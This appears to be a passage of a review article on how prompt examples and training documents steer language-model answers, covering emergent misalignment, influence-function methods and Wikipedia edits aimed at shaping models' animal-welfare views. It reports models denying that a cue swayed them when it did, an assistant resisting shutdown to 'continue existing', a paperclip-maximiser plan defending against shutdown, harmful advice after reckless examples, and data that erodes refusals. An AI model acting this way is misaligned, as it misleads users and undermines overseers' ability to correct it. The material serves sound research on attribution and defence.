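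In 78% of 5,200 choices made under conditions where the cue had significantly backfired, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference. Nearly all of the 5,200 choices came from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek made 100 of them and acknowledged an effect in 92% of those.

Blandfort and colleagues describe the denials as inconsistent with the models' behaviour. This is true of the conditions as a whole but less clear for single answers. If a cue changes a model's choices by 20 points, many of those choices would have been the same without it, so a denial can be correct. In one case, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had ignored a remark about saving elderly people and had chosen the other group because it was larger, three people against two. This may well have been accurate, since GPT-5.2 almost always chose the larger group anyway, except where wealth was involved.

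GPT-5.2's denials that the cue mattered are still a poor substitute for measurement, because the model gave them so often in conditions where the cue clearly did matter. To check a single answer, a researcher would have to ask the same question many times with and without the cue, as measuring the leave-one-out effect requires.

### Bad examples on one subject, bad answers on others

In the triage and BBQ tests, the examples concerned the same kind of choice as the question. Examples can also change answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers first observed emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad examples lead to broadly harmful behaviour, in fine-tuned models. Afonin and colleagues showed in 2025 that examples in the prompt can cause it too. They explain it as a conflict between safety and the model's tendency to follow the context.

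In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what makes such examples work. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight questions with reckless answers, either all about finance or all about extreme sports. The model then answered one of 64 other questions, many about unrelated topics such as philosophy or personal wishes. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100, and coherent answers below 30 counted as misaligned.

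Averaged over ten sets of examples per subject, 30.6% of answers were misaligned after the finance examples and 32.3% after the sports examples. When the same reckless advice appeared as excerpts from documents, the rates were 0.6% and 0.8%. Human raters who did not know which format had produced each answer found nearly the same difference in a sample.

The effect was about as strong on the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime, at 28.6% and 31.4%. One question came from a person who felt isolated after moving abroad. Gemini advised cutting off all contact with friends and family back home after the reckless examples, but suggested learning a few basic phrases after the document excerpts.

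Liu and colleagues then presented one set of financial advice in several ways:

| How the advice appeared | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers marked as negative examples | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers marked as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A log of an assistant's earlier answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in that style | 52.3% |
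| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

The model gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained harmful answers in a form that encouraged it to continue them. Neither the question-and-answer format nor the harmful content was enough by itself, and the instruction alone had no effect. When Liu and colleagues replaced the reckless advice with safe advice of the same length and told the model to continue in that style, none of its answers were misaligned.

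This matters for systems that retrieve precedents, because they can put the same past case into the prompt as evidence or as a pattern to continue. Liu and colleagues tested Gemini on finance and sports questions, using documents retrieved from a collection that was half harmful. When they presented the documents in the prompt as evidence, 1.0% of the finance answers and 2.6% of the sports answers were unsafe. When they instructed the model to follow the documents' approach, the rates were 18.8% and 54.5%. The effect on unrelated questions was weaker, and for finance it was not statistically significant.

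Very few examples were needed. With one set of finance examples, the rate was 40.6% after two, 39.7% after eight and 7.8% after 64. Refusals became more common as the prompt grew, which may explain the fall, although the longer prompts also contained different examples. When the examples stated false beliefs instead of giving reckless advice, the rate was 3.3% after two and 16.1% after four. Liu and colleagues did not test prompts with only one example.

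The gap between examples and documents also depended on which set of eight examples was used, ranging from 11 to 41 points for finance and from 20 to 44 for sports. Some of this variation is chance, since the model answered each question only once per set, but a few especially reckless answers in the examples may have had a disproportionate effect. Removing the examples one at a time would show whether they did.

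The effect also depended on the model. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time after the finance examples. Kimi K2.5 showed a weak effect with false beliefs and practically none with finance. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but these models answered only 32 times in each condition, so the test could easily have missed a true rate of several percent.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary obedience would produce much the same pattern, because a model that follows harmful examples will give harmful answers. Whoever wrote the prompt may have wanted those answers. But in many applications, a developer or a retrieval program supplies the examples and someone else asks the question. The person who felt isolated abroad, for instance, would have had no part in choosing the examples of reckless financial advice.

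Liu and colleagues prevented misaligned answers from Gemini by adding a short system message stating that the material was untrusted evidence. A developer writes the system message, and it takes priority over the user's text. Prompts that told the model to copy the reckless answers had produced misaligned answers between 40% and 56% of the time, but with the system message, each type of prompt produced none in 105 answers. The researchers did not test prompts designed to get around such a message.

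## How the influence of one training document is estimated

Retraining a large model to measure one document's leave-one-out effect is usually too expensive. The influence function instead estimates that effect from the trained model. It is very accurate for simple statistical models, but researchers disagree about how well it works for large language models.

### The formula

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make its average loss as small as possible. The loss on a document is high when the model gives the document's words a low probability. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, set out the full derivation, which begins by giving one document, *z*, a small extra weight ε. Training then minimises:

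(average loss on all *n* documents) + ε × (loss on *z*)

Setting ε = 0 gives ordinary training, while setting ε = −1/*n* is equivalent to removing the document, because the extra term cancels the document's share of the average.

The next step is to see how the parameters move. At a minimum, the average loss has a slope of zero in every direction. The extra term adds a slope of ε∇L(*z*), so the parameters have to move until the rest of the loss balances it. If H describes how the average slope changes as the parameters move, then for a small ε the balance is H × (change in parameters) + ε∇L(*z*) = 0, and therefore:

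change in parameters ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

The last step is to see how this movement affects the output of interest, φ, such as the log of the probability of the answer "wrong". Multiplying the change in each parameter by φ's sensitivity to that parameter, and adding up the results, gives the change in φ. With ε = −1/*n*, the formula is:

change in φ when *z* is removed ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

Each factor has a plain meaning:

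- ∇L(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on the document. It lists how fast that loss rises as each parameter increases. If the model already predicts the document almost perfectly, the gradient is close to zero.
- H is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the average loss curves for every pair of parameters. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the document's pull into a movement. Where the loss curves steeply, the parameters hardly move, because even a small movement would make the model worse on the other documents.
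- ∇φ lists how fast the output changes as each parameter increases. The ᵀ only indicates that matching entries are multiplied and added up.
- 1/*n* is the document's share of the training data.

A training document can change a model's parameters a lot and still have no influence on its answer to a particular question, if the change is in a direction that doesn't affect that answer.

### An example with one parameter

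Suppose ten people score how wrong it is to skip a friend's wedding for work. Nine give it 0.2 and one gives it 1.0. The model is a single number, θ, and the loss on each score is ½(θ − score)². Training sets θ to the mean score, 0.28.

For the odd case, the gradient is 0.28 − 1.0 = −0.72. The curvature of this loss is 1 everywhere, so its inverse is also 1. The output is θ itself, so its sensitivity to θ is 1 as well. The predicted shift from removing the odd case is:

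(1/10) × 1 × 1 × (−0.72) = −0.072

Without the odd case, the mean is 0.20, so the true shift is −0.08. The formula falls short because it keeps the curvature of the full set of ten. After the removal, only nine cases hold θ in place, and dividing −0.72 by 9 instead of 10 gives exactly −0.08. In a set of 1,000 cases, the same error would be only a tenth of one percent of the shift. (The leave-one-out effect subtracts in the other direction, so here it is +0.08, with an estimate of +0.072.)

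Removing an ordinary case has a predicted effect of +0.008 and a true effect of about +0.009. The odd case therefore has nine times the influence of an ordinary one, although all ten have the same weight in the mean.

### Why large models need approximations

The Hessian of a large model is far too big to compute. For a model with 52 billion parameters, it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. The document gradients are also an obstacle, because calculating one for every training document takes about as much compute as training the model, and a naive search repeats this for every new question.

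The derivation also assumes that training reaches a single best setting of the parameters. Neural networks usually have many settings that fit the data equally well, and developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The loss can then be flat or curve downwards in some directions, and H⁻¹ may not exist. Researchers therefore replace H with a related table that has no negative curvature, and add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction.

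*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) explains that the modified formula describes a small adjustment to the finished model instead of the result of retraining from scratch, which could be a very different model. The adjustment changes the fit to one document while keeping the parameters, and the outputs on other data, close to what they were.

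### EK-FAC, TrackStar and MAGIC

EK-FAC keeps the modified formula but simplifies the curvature table. It ignores interactions between the network's layers, the stages through which a text passes. Within each layer, it builds the table from two much smaller ones, one describing the numbers that enter the layer and the other describing the gradients at its output. It then corrects the result by re-estimating the curvature along each main direction. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes about three million entries, including the correction, instead of a trillion.

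Researchers fit EK-FAC once for each model and reuse it for every question. Grosse and colleagues found that it matched the small-adjustment calculation about as well as an older method that can need thousands of steps per question, but they did not compare it with retraining.

TrackStar, introduced in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), is a refined form of gradient similarity. The plain form checks whether the document's gradient points the same way as the question's gradient, ignoring curvature. If it does, a training step on the document will also make the answer more likely. TrackStar scales down parameters whose gradients are usually large, compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers, and reduces the weight of directions that all questions of the same type share. It then gives every gradient a length of 1,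 so that long documents don't dominate.

This last correction makes the score a cosine similarity, so it doesn't measure how much an answer's probability would change. But the program can store the compressed gradients and search them again for each new question. Chang and colleagues did this for all 365 million passages used to train a model with 8 billion parameters, and the stored gradients took up 87 terabytes.

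Both methods, as described here, analyze only the finished model. If the model learned a common fact early in training, the gradients for that fact may have almost disappeared by the end. Chang and colleagues suggest this as one reason TrackStar did worse on very common facts.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids this problem by tracing the influence back through the whole training run. It starts with the effect of the final parameters on the output, then goes back one training step at a time, calculating how each document's weight affected that step and adding up the contributions. This gives the exact effect of a tiny change in a document's weight, without using a Hessian or assuming that training reached a minimum. The backward calculation comes from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which applied it to models with up to 2 billion parameters.

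The result holds for one training run, with the starting parameters and the order of the documents fixed. Fixing these removes the random variation that makes ordinary retraining experiments noisy. Studying a single run also makes more sense when someone wants to know why a specific model gave a specific verdict.

| Method | What the score estimates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Effect of a small change in a document's weight on the finished model, kept close to its present state | One curvature fit per model, then a gradient for every candidate document |
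| TrackStar | How closely the document's gradient lines up with the question's, after corrections | One stored gradient per document |
| MAGIC | Effect of a small change in a document's weight on the outcome of one training run | Three to five times the cost of training, for each question |

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained the model and compared its actual losses with the ones MAGIC predicted. They repeated this for many random subsets. For Gemma-2B, a small language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97. EK-FAC and an older gradient method did no better than guessing. MAGIC became less accurate when they removed larger shares of the data, up to 20%, because it uses a linear approximation of a nonlinear relationship.

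MAGIC needs a lot of computation, but it is feasible. If the same ratio held for Delphi and its 72-hour training run, one question would take nine to fifteen days on the same hardware, and that calculation would cover every judgement in the Norm Bank at once. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* aims to reduce the computation further by recovering the results for many questions together. MAGIC also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the weights, and standard procedures often need to be modified first.

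### What influence looks like in a large model

Grosse and colleagues carried out the first study of this kind on large language models, using four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. For each prompt and answer, they used EK-FAC to estimate how much one extra copy of a training passage would raise the log of the answer's probability. In most experiments, they searched at least 10 million passages.

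A small share of the passages had much of the influence. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. But no single passage dominated. For eight questions put to the largest model, no passage had an influence above 1, which would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7, and influences above 0.1, which would raise it by about a tenth, were rare.

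Grosse and colleagues conclude that the answers came from the combined effect of many passages. This doesn't settle how far one passage could move a moral verdict. Many of the answers they studied were at least a sentence long, so a passage that multiplies an answer's probability by 1.1 or even 2.7 explains very little of how the model came to produce it. But when a model gives almost equal probability to "wrong" and "acceptable", an effect of that size could decide the answer.

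For larger models, the most influential passages resembled the model's answer in more abstract ways. In one test, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to "continue existing". For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with this answer but had nothing to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the top passage was a science fiction scene in which the computer Hal asks why a scientist cannot stay with him. Another described a man close to death in a desert.

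Two other answers, in which the assistant played a dangerous AI, gave similar results. One was a plan to make as many paperclips as possible, which included defending the factory against attempts to shut it down. An influential passage for the smallest model was just the word "paper" repeated, while nearly all the most influential passages for the largest model were articles about catastrophic risks from powerful AI.

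Grosse and colleagues interpret this as imitation at an abstract level rather than copying or sophisticated planning. They found no near-identical sentences in the training data, and their search would probably have found any that existed. If moral verdicts work the same way, a training story about a missed wedding could influence a model's answer to a question about a broken promise, even if the story and the question share no words.

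The influence of a training sentence depended on its word order. The researchers invented a president, Zorald Pfaff, and asked the model to complete a sentence that gave his office first and his name second. Training sentences in the same order had a strong influence, while those that put the name first had much less. A moral rule such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am" puts the judgement before the act, while a question to a chatbot usually puts the act first. The rule might therefore have less influence than its content suggests, though the study did not test moral rules.

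These results are limited because the influence scores came from smaller models that had not been fine-tuned, while many of the answers came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant. The scores can suggest how a model became able to produce an answer, but not why the assistant gave that answer rather than another. The calculations also left out some of the models' parameters, including those that let the network relate words to each other.

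### Do the scores find the right documents?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) made the most direct challenge to influence functions in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on small datasets where they knew which examples should matter. In one test, they mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones, took a harmful answer from the resulting model, and checked whether the training example with the highest influence score was one of the 20.

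The three methods tested for estimating influence included plain gradient similarity, but not EK-FAC, TrackStar or MAGIC. They were compared with a simpler method that looks for training examples with similar activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a text. The table shows how often the top-ranked example came from the expected category, across both models.

| Task | Influence methods | Similar activations |
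|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, half of the data | 82.5–95.0% | 97.5–100% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1–21.2% | 96.0–97.7% |
| Same emotion, out of five | 26.7–43.8% | 88.5–92.2% |
| Same grammatical task, out of ten | 14.0–54.1% | 100% |
| Same type of arithmetic, out of ten | 94.0–99.0% | 100% |
| Same hidden trigger phrase, out of five | 16.3–42.6% | 95.7–100% |

When 8% of the training examples were harmful, picking one at random would have found a harmful example 8% of the time. All three influence methods did worse than this on Llama 2. For instance, one of them traced instructions for insider trading to an example about recycling paper.

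The comparison somewhat favours similar activations, because Li and colleagues assume that the most influential example belongs to the same category as the answer. Chang and colleagues show that the passages most relevant to a fact are not always the most influential. They took one extra training step on each retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of a correct fact. Passages that TrackStar selected from a set of Wikipedia sentences raised this probability by 0.90% on average. Passages from BM25, a standard search method based on shared words, raised it by 0.41%, although BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated the fact. Even the sentences labelled as stating the fact raised it by only 0.52%.

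But this can't excuse the result for harmful examples. Fine-tuning on harmless examples alone left Llama 2 giving harmful answers 0.48% of the time, and adding the 20 harmful ones raised this to about 90%. Together, the harmful examples clearly caused the behaviour, so a useful method should have ranked them above a text about recycling.

Li and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that the approximations are poor. In a large model, damping can outweigh the curvature, so the formula measures little more than gradient similarity. The second is that fine-tuning may not converge to a clear minimum. The third, which they consider the most fundamental, is that the formula measures changes in parameters, which needn't match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless and on harmful data moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance (0.13), but only the harmful data made it unsafe.

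This last finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula multiplies the parameters' movement by ∇φ, which picks out the part that affects the output. Two movements of equal length can therefore have very different scores. MAGIC's results also favour the first explanation, since an exact calculation predicted the effects of retraining well where approximations failed.

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, blame the way Li and colleagues combined the scores. An influence score combines contributions from every layer of the network, by default through averaging. Opposite contributions can then cancel out, and one layer with very large numbers can outweigh the others. Vitel and Chhabra found that the middle attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other, gave better estimates. Combining rankings or votes from each layer also often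 worked better than averaging the scores. They tested these methods on finding mislabelled examples in standard language tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about the failures with harmful data.

### A test with known causes

Sindlinger and colleagues used a stricter design that first established which texts had taught the model a particular ability. They chose a property, such as a type of grammatical construction, and separated the training sentences that had it from those that didn't. They then trained one model on everything and another with the sentences that had the property removed. If only the first model could handle the construction, the removed sentences must have been responsible as a group. They could then check whether influence scores picked out those sentences.

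The models were small and were trained on up to 5.6 billion words and word fragments. The researchers compared plain gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the final correction. They scored each training sentence by how much more it supported a correct sentence than an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" rather than "The boy hurt herself".

Sentences with the property scored higher on average than the rest, but their share of the ten highest-scoring sentences varied widely. With the best method for each property, that share was 86% for "there are" sentences with words like "few", about half for two other constructions, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". BM25 found the reflexives perfectly by matching words. For facts about the world, the share was at most 35%. K-FAC was the most consistent method and gradient similarity was the weakest.

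Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it links "boy" to a masculine pronoun and could help a model prefer "himself". For facts, the connection was often looser. With the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences found by K-FAC mentioned only one of the two things in the fact, such as Paris but not France, and only 19% mentioned both.

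These percentages are not error rates, because a sentence about Paris alone may have made "Paris" a more likely answer. Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without individual sentences to check. The scores can still mislead someone who treats the top-scoring documents as the reasons for an answer. For a verdict about a missed wedding, the top results might include stories that condemn the absence, stories that merely mention weddings, and texts that often use the word "wrong".

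### Removing an example and rewriting it

Another reply, in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is that the scores can find important examples even though removing high-scoring examples often does little. The paper studies abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. It uses EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their influence on the probability of 300 sample responses, most of them to questions with an unknown answer or a false premise.

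They then took the 2.5% of examples with the most positive scores and the 2.5% with the most negative. For each group, they deleted the examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers to encourage or discourage abstention. After each change, they retrained four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

Deleting and doubling had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Rewriting the answers reliably moved abstention in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting the same number of random examples.

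In a safety test of one of the models, OLMo2-7B, rewriting influential training examples had a larger effect than deleting them. On HarmBench, which measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, the unmodified model scored 0.84. Deleting the examples with the most positive influence on refusals left the score at 0.83, while rewriting their answers to discourage refusal reduced it to 0.42. Rewriting random examples in the same way reduced it to 0.63. When the new answers instead encouraged refusal, the model rejected more harmless requests.

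Removing a case and rewriting it can have very different effects, as the mean of ten scores shows. Removing an ordinary case with a score of 0.2 raises the mean by about 0.009. Changing that score to 1.0 raises it by 0.08, nine times as much. Removal has little effect because eight other cases have the same score, but a new score adds information that the others don't contain. This redundancy may explain part of what Luo and colleagues found, although they didn't test it.

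Removing a moral precedent shows whether the model's verdict depended on it, while rewriting the precedent's own verdict shows how much damage a wrong label could do. A case can seem harmless when it is removed but be dangerous when its verdict is rewritten. However, Luo and colleagues changed 2.5% of the data at a time, so their results don't show what a single rewritten example can do.

### Lower loss and changed verdicts

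Influence scores usually measure a change in the loss on a chosen text, and the same change can flip one verdict and leave another unchanged. Suppose a document raises the log probability of "wrong" by 0.1, and "acceptable" is the only other answer. A probability of 0.46 rises to about 0.51, which flips the verdict, but a probability of 0.10 rises only to about 0.11.

A small error in the estimate can lead to a wrong prediction about whether the verdict changes when the mean is close to the dividing line. In the example with ten scores, suppose a program answers "wrong" whenever the mean is above 0.205. The formula gives an estimated mean of 0.208 without the odd case, so the verdict should stay the same. The true mean without that case is 0.20, so the verdict actually changes.

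A document can also lower the loss without favouring either side. A collection of short moral judgements may teach a model to answer in one or two words, which makes both "wrong" and "acceptable" more likely than a long reply. If the researcher measures only the probability of "wrong", this looks like support for that verdict. A better choice for φ is the difference between the two:

φ = log(probability of "wrong") − log(probability of "acceptable")

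The verdict changes when φ crosses zero. Sindlinger and colleagues used the same kind of contrast in their grammar tests. For two of the four constructions, scores based on the correct sentence alone were not enough to find the relevant training sentences. They also cite Concept Influence, which replaces the loss with a measure of a particular trait.

Longer answers make the problem worse. If the chosen text is "It's wrong, because you had promised to be there", the loss is the sum of the losses on every word. A document about promises could lower that sum by making the justification easier to predict, without changing the probability of the verdict, "wrong".

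Ilyas and Engstrom report a high correlation for MAGIC, but this too is a result about losses. To test the method on verdicts, a researcher could choose questions on which the model is almost evenly divided, use the difference above as φ, and retrain without the document with the highest score. Because MAGIC fixes the random choices in training, a single retraining would show whether the verdict in that run depended on that document.

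## Documents that change how a model treats a moral subject

In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) applied TrackStar and MAGIC to a real campaign by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add sourced material about animal welfare to Wikipedia articles on subjects such as fast-food chains, supermarkets and politicians. The volunteers had made 125 edits on 115 pages. Developers train nearly every major language model on Wikipedia and often give it extra weight, so a small group of editors could in principle affect many models at once.

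### Three tests of the edits

The researchers wrote 80 questions about animal welfare, such as "What is Supermarket D's animal welfare policy?" (the paper replaces real names with letters). Another 90 questions asked other things about the same companies and people, such as the number of stores. If the edits scored high only because they were long or well written, they should score high for both sets.

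In their first test, Brazilek and colleagues used TrackStar, which compares gradients, on Llama 3.1 8B. They paired each of 36 edited sections with a section on another subject from the same article, such as the company's history, so by chance the edited sections would fill half of the top places. Edited sections made up 68% of the five highest-scoring sections for welfare questions. For general questions they made up 52%, which is no different from chance.

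TrackStar can score a text whether or not the model trained on it, so this result doesn't show that Llama learned anything from the edits. The general questions are also a weaker check than they seem. If TrackStar favours relevant text, it should favour a section about store locations when the question is about the number of stores, and the edits' share should fall well below half. The share stayed at 52%, perhaps because the paired sections rarely covered what the questions asked.

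For the second test, the researchers fine-tuned the smaller Llama 3.2 1B on 118 texts from the edits and 118 random Wikipedia passages. They used MAGIC to trace each text's influence through training, for five different training orders. In every order, all ten of the most influential texts for welfare questions were edits. For general questions, four to six of the top ten were. Chance alone would produce ten out of ten about once in 1,250 tries.

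Each edit had a small effect. On average, removing one would raise the loss on welfare questions by about 0.003 to 0.004 more than removing a random passage. But if these effects are additive, removing all 118 edits would raise the loss by 0.3 to 0.5 more than removing the 118 random passages.

In the third test, Brazilek and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the edits and another on the random passages. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 8.4 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 8.4 equally likely words or word fragments at each step.

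| Model | Perplexity on welfare text | Perplexity on random passages |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on the edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained on random passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

Each model became better at predicting the kind of text it was trained on. The model trained on the edits had 29% lower perplexity on welfare text than the original model, and 32% lower than the model trained on random passages. Training on random passages reduced perplexity on random passages by 26%, so the effect of the edits was not unusually large.

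The model trained on the edited sections may also have partly memorised the welfare text. The abstract calls this text "held-out", but the method section describes training that model on all 118 edited sections and then testing both models on the same two sets of text.

### Which edits ranked highest

The edits that ranked high most consistently contained specific, dated facts. One described a restaurant group's commitment to phase out eggs from battery cages and an animal-welfare organisation's criticism of the group's slow progress. This edit ranked in the top ten in four of the five training orders. An edit about a supermarket's commitment to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027 and another about a politician's record on a ballot measure on farm animal confinement each reached the top ten in three orders. Edits that gave scorecard ratings or briefly stated a politician's position did not consistently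 rank near the top.

Brazilek and colleagues did not compare versions of the same edit with and without dates, so the dates may not be the reason. A detailed section may also be longer or share more words with the questions.

The exact ranks changed with the training order. As an internal check, the researchers left out five subsets of the training data, and MAGIC ranked their effects perfectly in all ten runs. The ranks can still differ between runs because each MAGIC score applies to only one training run.

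Other attribution methods have the same problem. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions and two related methods give noticeably different scores when the training data are shuffled. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) says that researchers usually average over several runs, and that all the questions put to one trained model share that run's random variation. Asking 80 questions therefore doesn't remove the variation. An edit that happened to come at a favourable moment in training could look influential for many of the questions.

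### From 236 texts to a chatbot's advice

The study provides good evidence that text about animal welfare helps a model predict other text about animal welfare. Its title refers to shaping "LLM values", which is a much larger claim.

One reason for doubt is that the second and third tests compared the edits with passages on unrelated subjects. Any text about animal welfare might have produced the same result, including text written by a meat company. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to test welfare text by other writers to find out whether the volunteers' framing matters.

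The paper states that it measured the quality of predictions, not what a chatbot tells people. Its example questions have no answers attached, and some are just search phrases, such as "Supermarket E cage free eggs". A lower loss on such a phrase does not necessarily change what the model would say in reply. However, *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, says that organisations can influence "what LLMs say on certain topics".

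The effects that Brazilek and colleagues measured came from fine-tuning on 236 texts, half of which were edits. Their estimate that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in a leading model wrongly starts from their small model's original training instead. It compares the roughly 1 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) in that training with 15 trillion for a leading model, then allows for the extra weight and repetition that Wikipedia receives. If each edited section has 200 tokens and counts nine times because of that weight and repetition, the edits would fall from half of the fine-tuning texts to about one part in 70 million of the larger model's training data.

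They also argue that news reports and press releases repeat the same facts and so reinforce the edits. This repetition makes a model more likely to learn the facts, but it also reduces the leave-one-out effect of the edits.

The authors have an interest in the result. Gnauck belongs to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, and Brazilek works at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a research group concerned with how AI treats animals. They disclose these affiliations and recommend Wikipedia editing to advocacy organisations as a cheap way to influence AI. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but a replication by people without a stake in the campaign would be valuable.

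### Training on matched pairs of passages

A later paper from the same group, *Assert, don't describe* (Brazilek and Dunn, 2026), comes closer to measuring a moral position. To test ten features of writing, Brazilek and Dunn constructed 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals, 100 for each feature. The passages in each pair describe the same situation but differ in one feature. In one pair testing moral vocabulary, one passage says there is a "moral duty" to free animals trapped in ventilation shafts, and the other says there is a "protocol".

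For each feature, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on the 100 passages with the feature and another on the 100 without it. They did this with five random seeds for each of two models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, making 200 fine-tuning runs in total. Neither model had been trained as a chatbot.

They then gave each model 50 questions with two prepared answers. One answer reaches a pro-welfare conclusion. The other acknowledges the concern for animals but decides differently, for example by accepting the harm as a reasonable trade-off. The two answers share nearly all their vocabulary about animal welfare, so a model can't favour one just because it has seen such words more often. The measure is:

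preference = (average log probability per word fragment of the pro-welfare answer) − (the same average for the other answer)

The table shows how much higher this preference was after training on passages with the feature than after training on passages without it.

| Feature | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
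| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluative statements | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Events happening now, not years ago | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First person | +0.003 (not significant) | not significant |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position from text that asserts it, but if the text only describes a scene, the model learns only about that scene. They advise people who write about animal welfare to assert a position.

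The numbers can be positive even when training made a model less favourable to animals. Llama's preference was 0.774 before fine-tuning. It fell to 0.656 after training on passages with emotion words and to 0.485 after training on passages without them, so the emotion words only made the drop smaller. Only moral vocabulary, evaluative statements and severe harm raised Llama's preference above its starting point.

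The numbers also don't show that verdicts changed. Both models already favoured the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions before fine-tuning, which left almost no room for improvement. Each run used 100 passages, so the results don't show what any one passage contributed.

The effect of certainty is harder to explain as the model learning a moral position. In the published example, one passage says that sensors have "conclusively confirmed" the presence of a trapped animal, and the other says that preliminary data suggest it. Neither takes a moral position, yet certainty had the largest effect on Llama. Brazilek and Dunn note that the pro-welfare answers in their test tend to be worded slightly more directly, while the other answers make more concessions. Training on confident sentences may therefore have made Llama favor confident answers, whatever their conclusion. To test this,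 researchers could make the pro-welfare answer the more cautious one in half of the questions.

Hedging and certainty are also nearly opposite ends of the same feature. Their results agree on Llama, but on Mistral hedging had a clear effect and certainty had almost none, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that assertion itself produces the effect.

### Two kinds of concrete detail

Concrete edits ranked highest in the Wikipedia study, but concrete passages weakened the pro-welfare preference in the second study. "Concrete" meant different things in the two studies, which mostly resolves the contradiction.

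Concrete detail meant names, dates and commitments in the Wikipedia edits, but sensations in the matched passages. In the concrete version of one passage, a crew member "felt the cold steel" of a vent panel and heard claws scraping, while in the abstract version the crew member "perceived the animal's movement". Neither version includes a company or a date. By contrast, a section about a broken promise on battery cages states facts with certainty and reports a criticism, so it also has some of the features that strengthened the preference in the second study.

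A section that names a supermarket and its cage-free eggs will help a model predict a question about that supermarket's eggs, but it won't necessarily make the model more likely to conclude that cages are wrong.

Brazilek and Dunn ran into this problem when they first measured perplexity on questions about animal welfare. They found strong effects for moral vocabulary and hedging, but these nearly vanished when they rewrote the passages so that both versions contained almost the same welfare vocabulary. The models had learned words such as "cruelty" without learning a view about cruelty. The Wikipedia study's third test also relied on perplexity and did not match vocabulary.

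They had also tried MAGIC, but as they added more pairs, the effects shrank towards zero and the largest ones changed direction. Two passages that differ in one feature have almost identical gradients, so random variation between runs can hide the difference. The task was easier in the Wikipedia study, where the texts were about different subjects.

Researchers could test the two explanations against each other by removing the names and dates from one copy of the Wikipedia edits and the criticism from another, then measuring perplexity and the preference between answers for each. If the explanation here is right, removing names and dates would mainly affect perplexity, and removing criticism would mainly affect the preference.

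### Effects that later training removes

Documents can change what a model writes, at least for a while. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that presented competent institutions and AI systems as naturally concerned for animals. Another model judged its written answers to 26 questions. The document-trained model scored 77%, compared with 40% for one trained on questions and compassionate answers.

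The documents did not include any instruction to care about animals, but they followed the advice to assert a position by containing confident claims, for instance that researchers had found empathy for non-human beings in AI systems trained to be helpful. They also contained about 27 times as much relevant text as the questions and answers, so the format may not explain the difference in scores.

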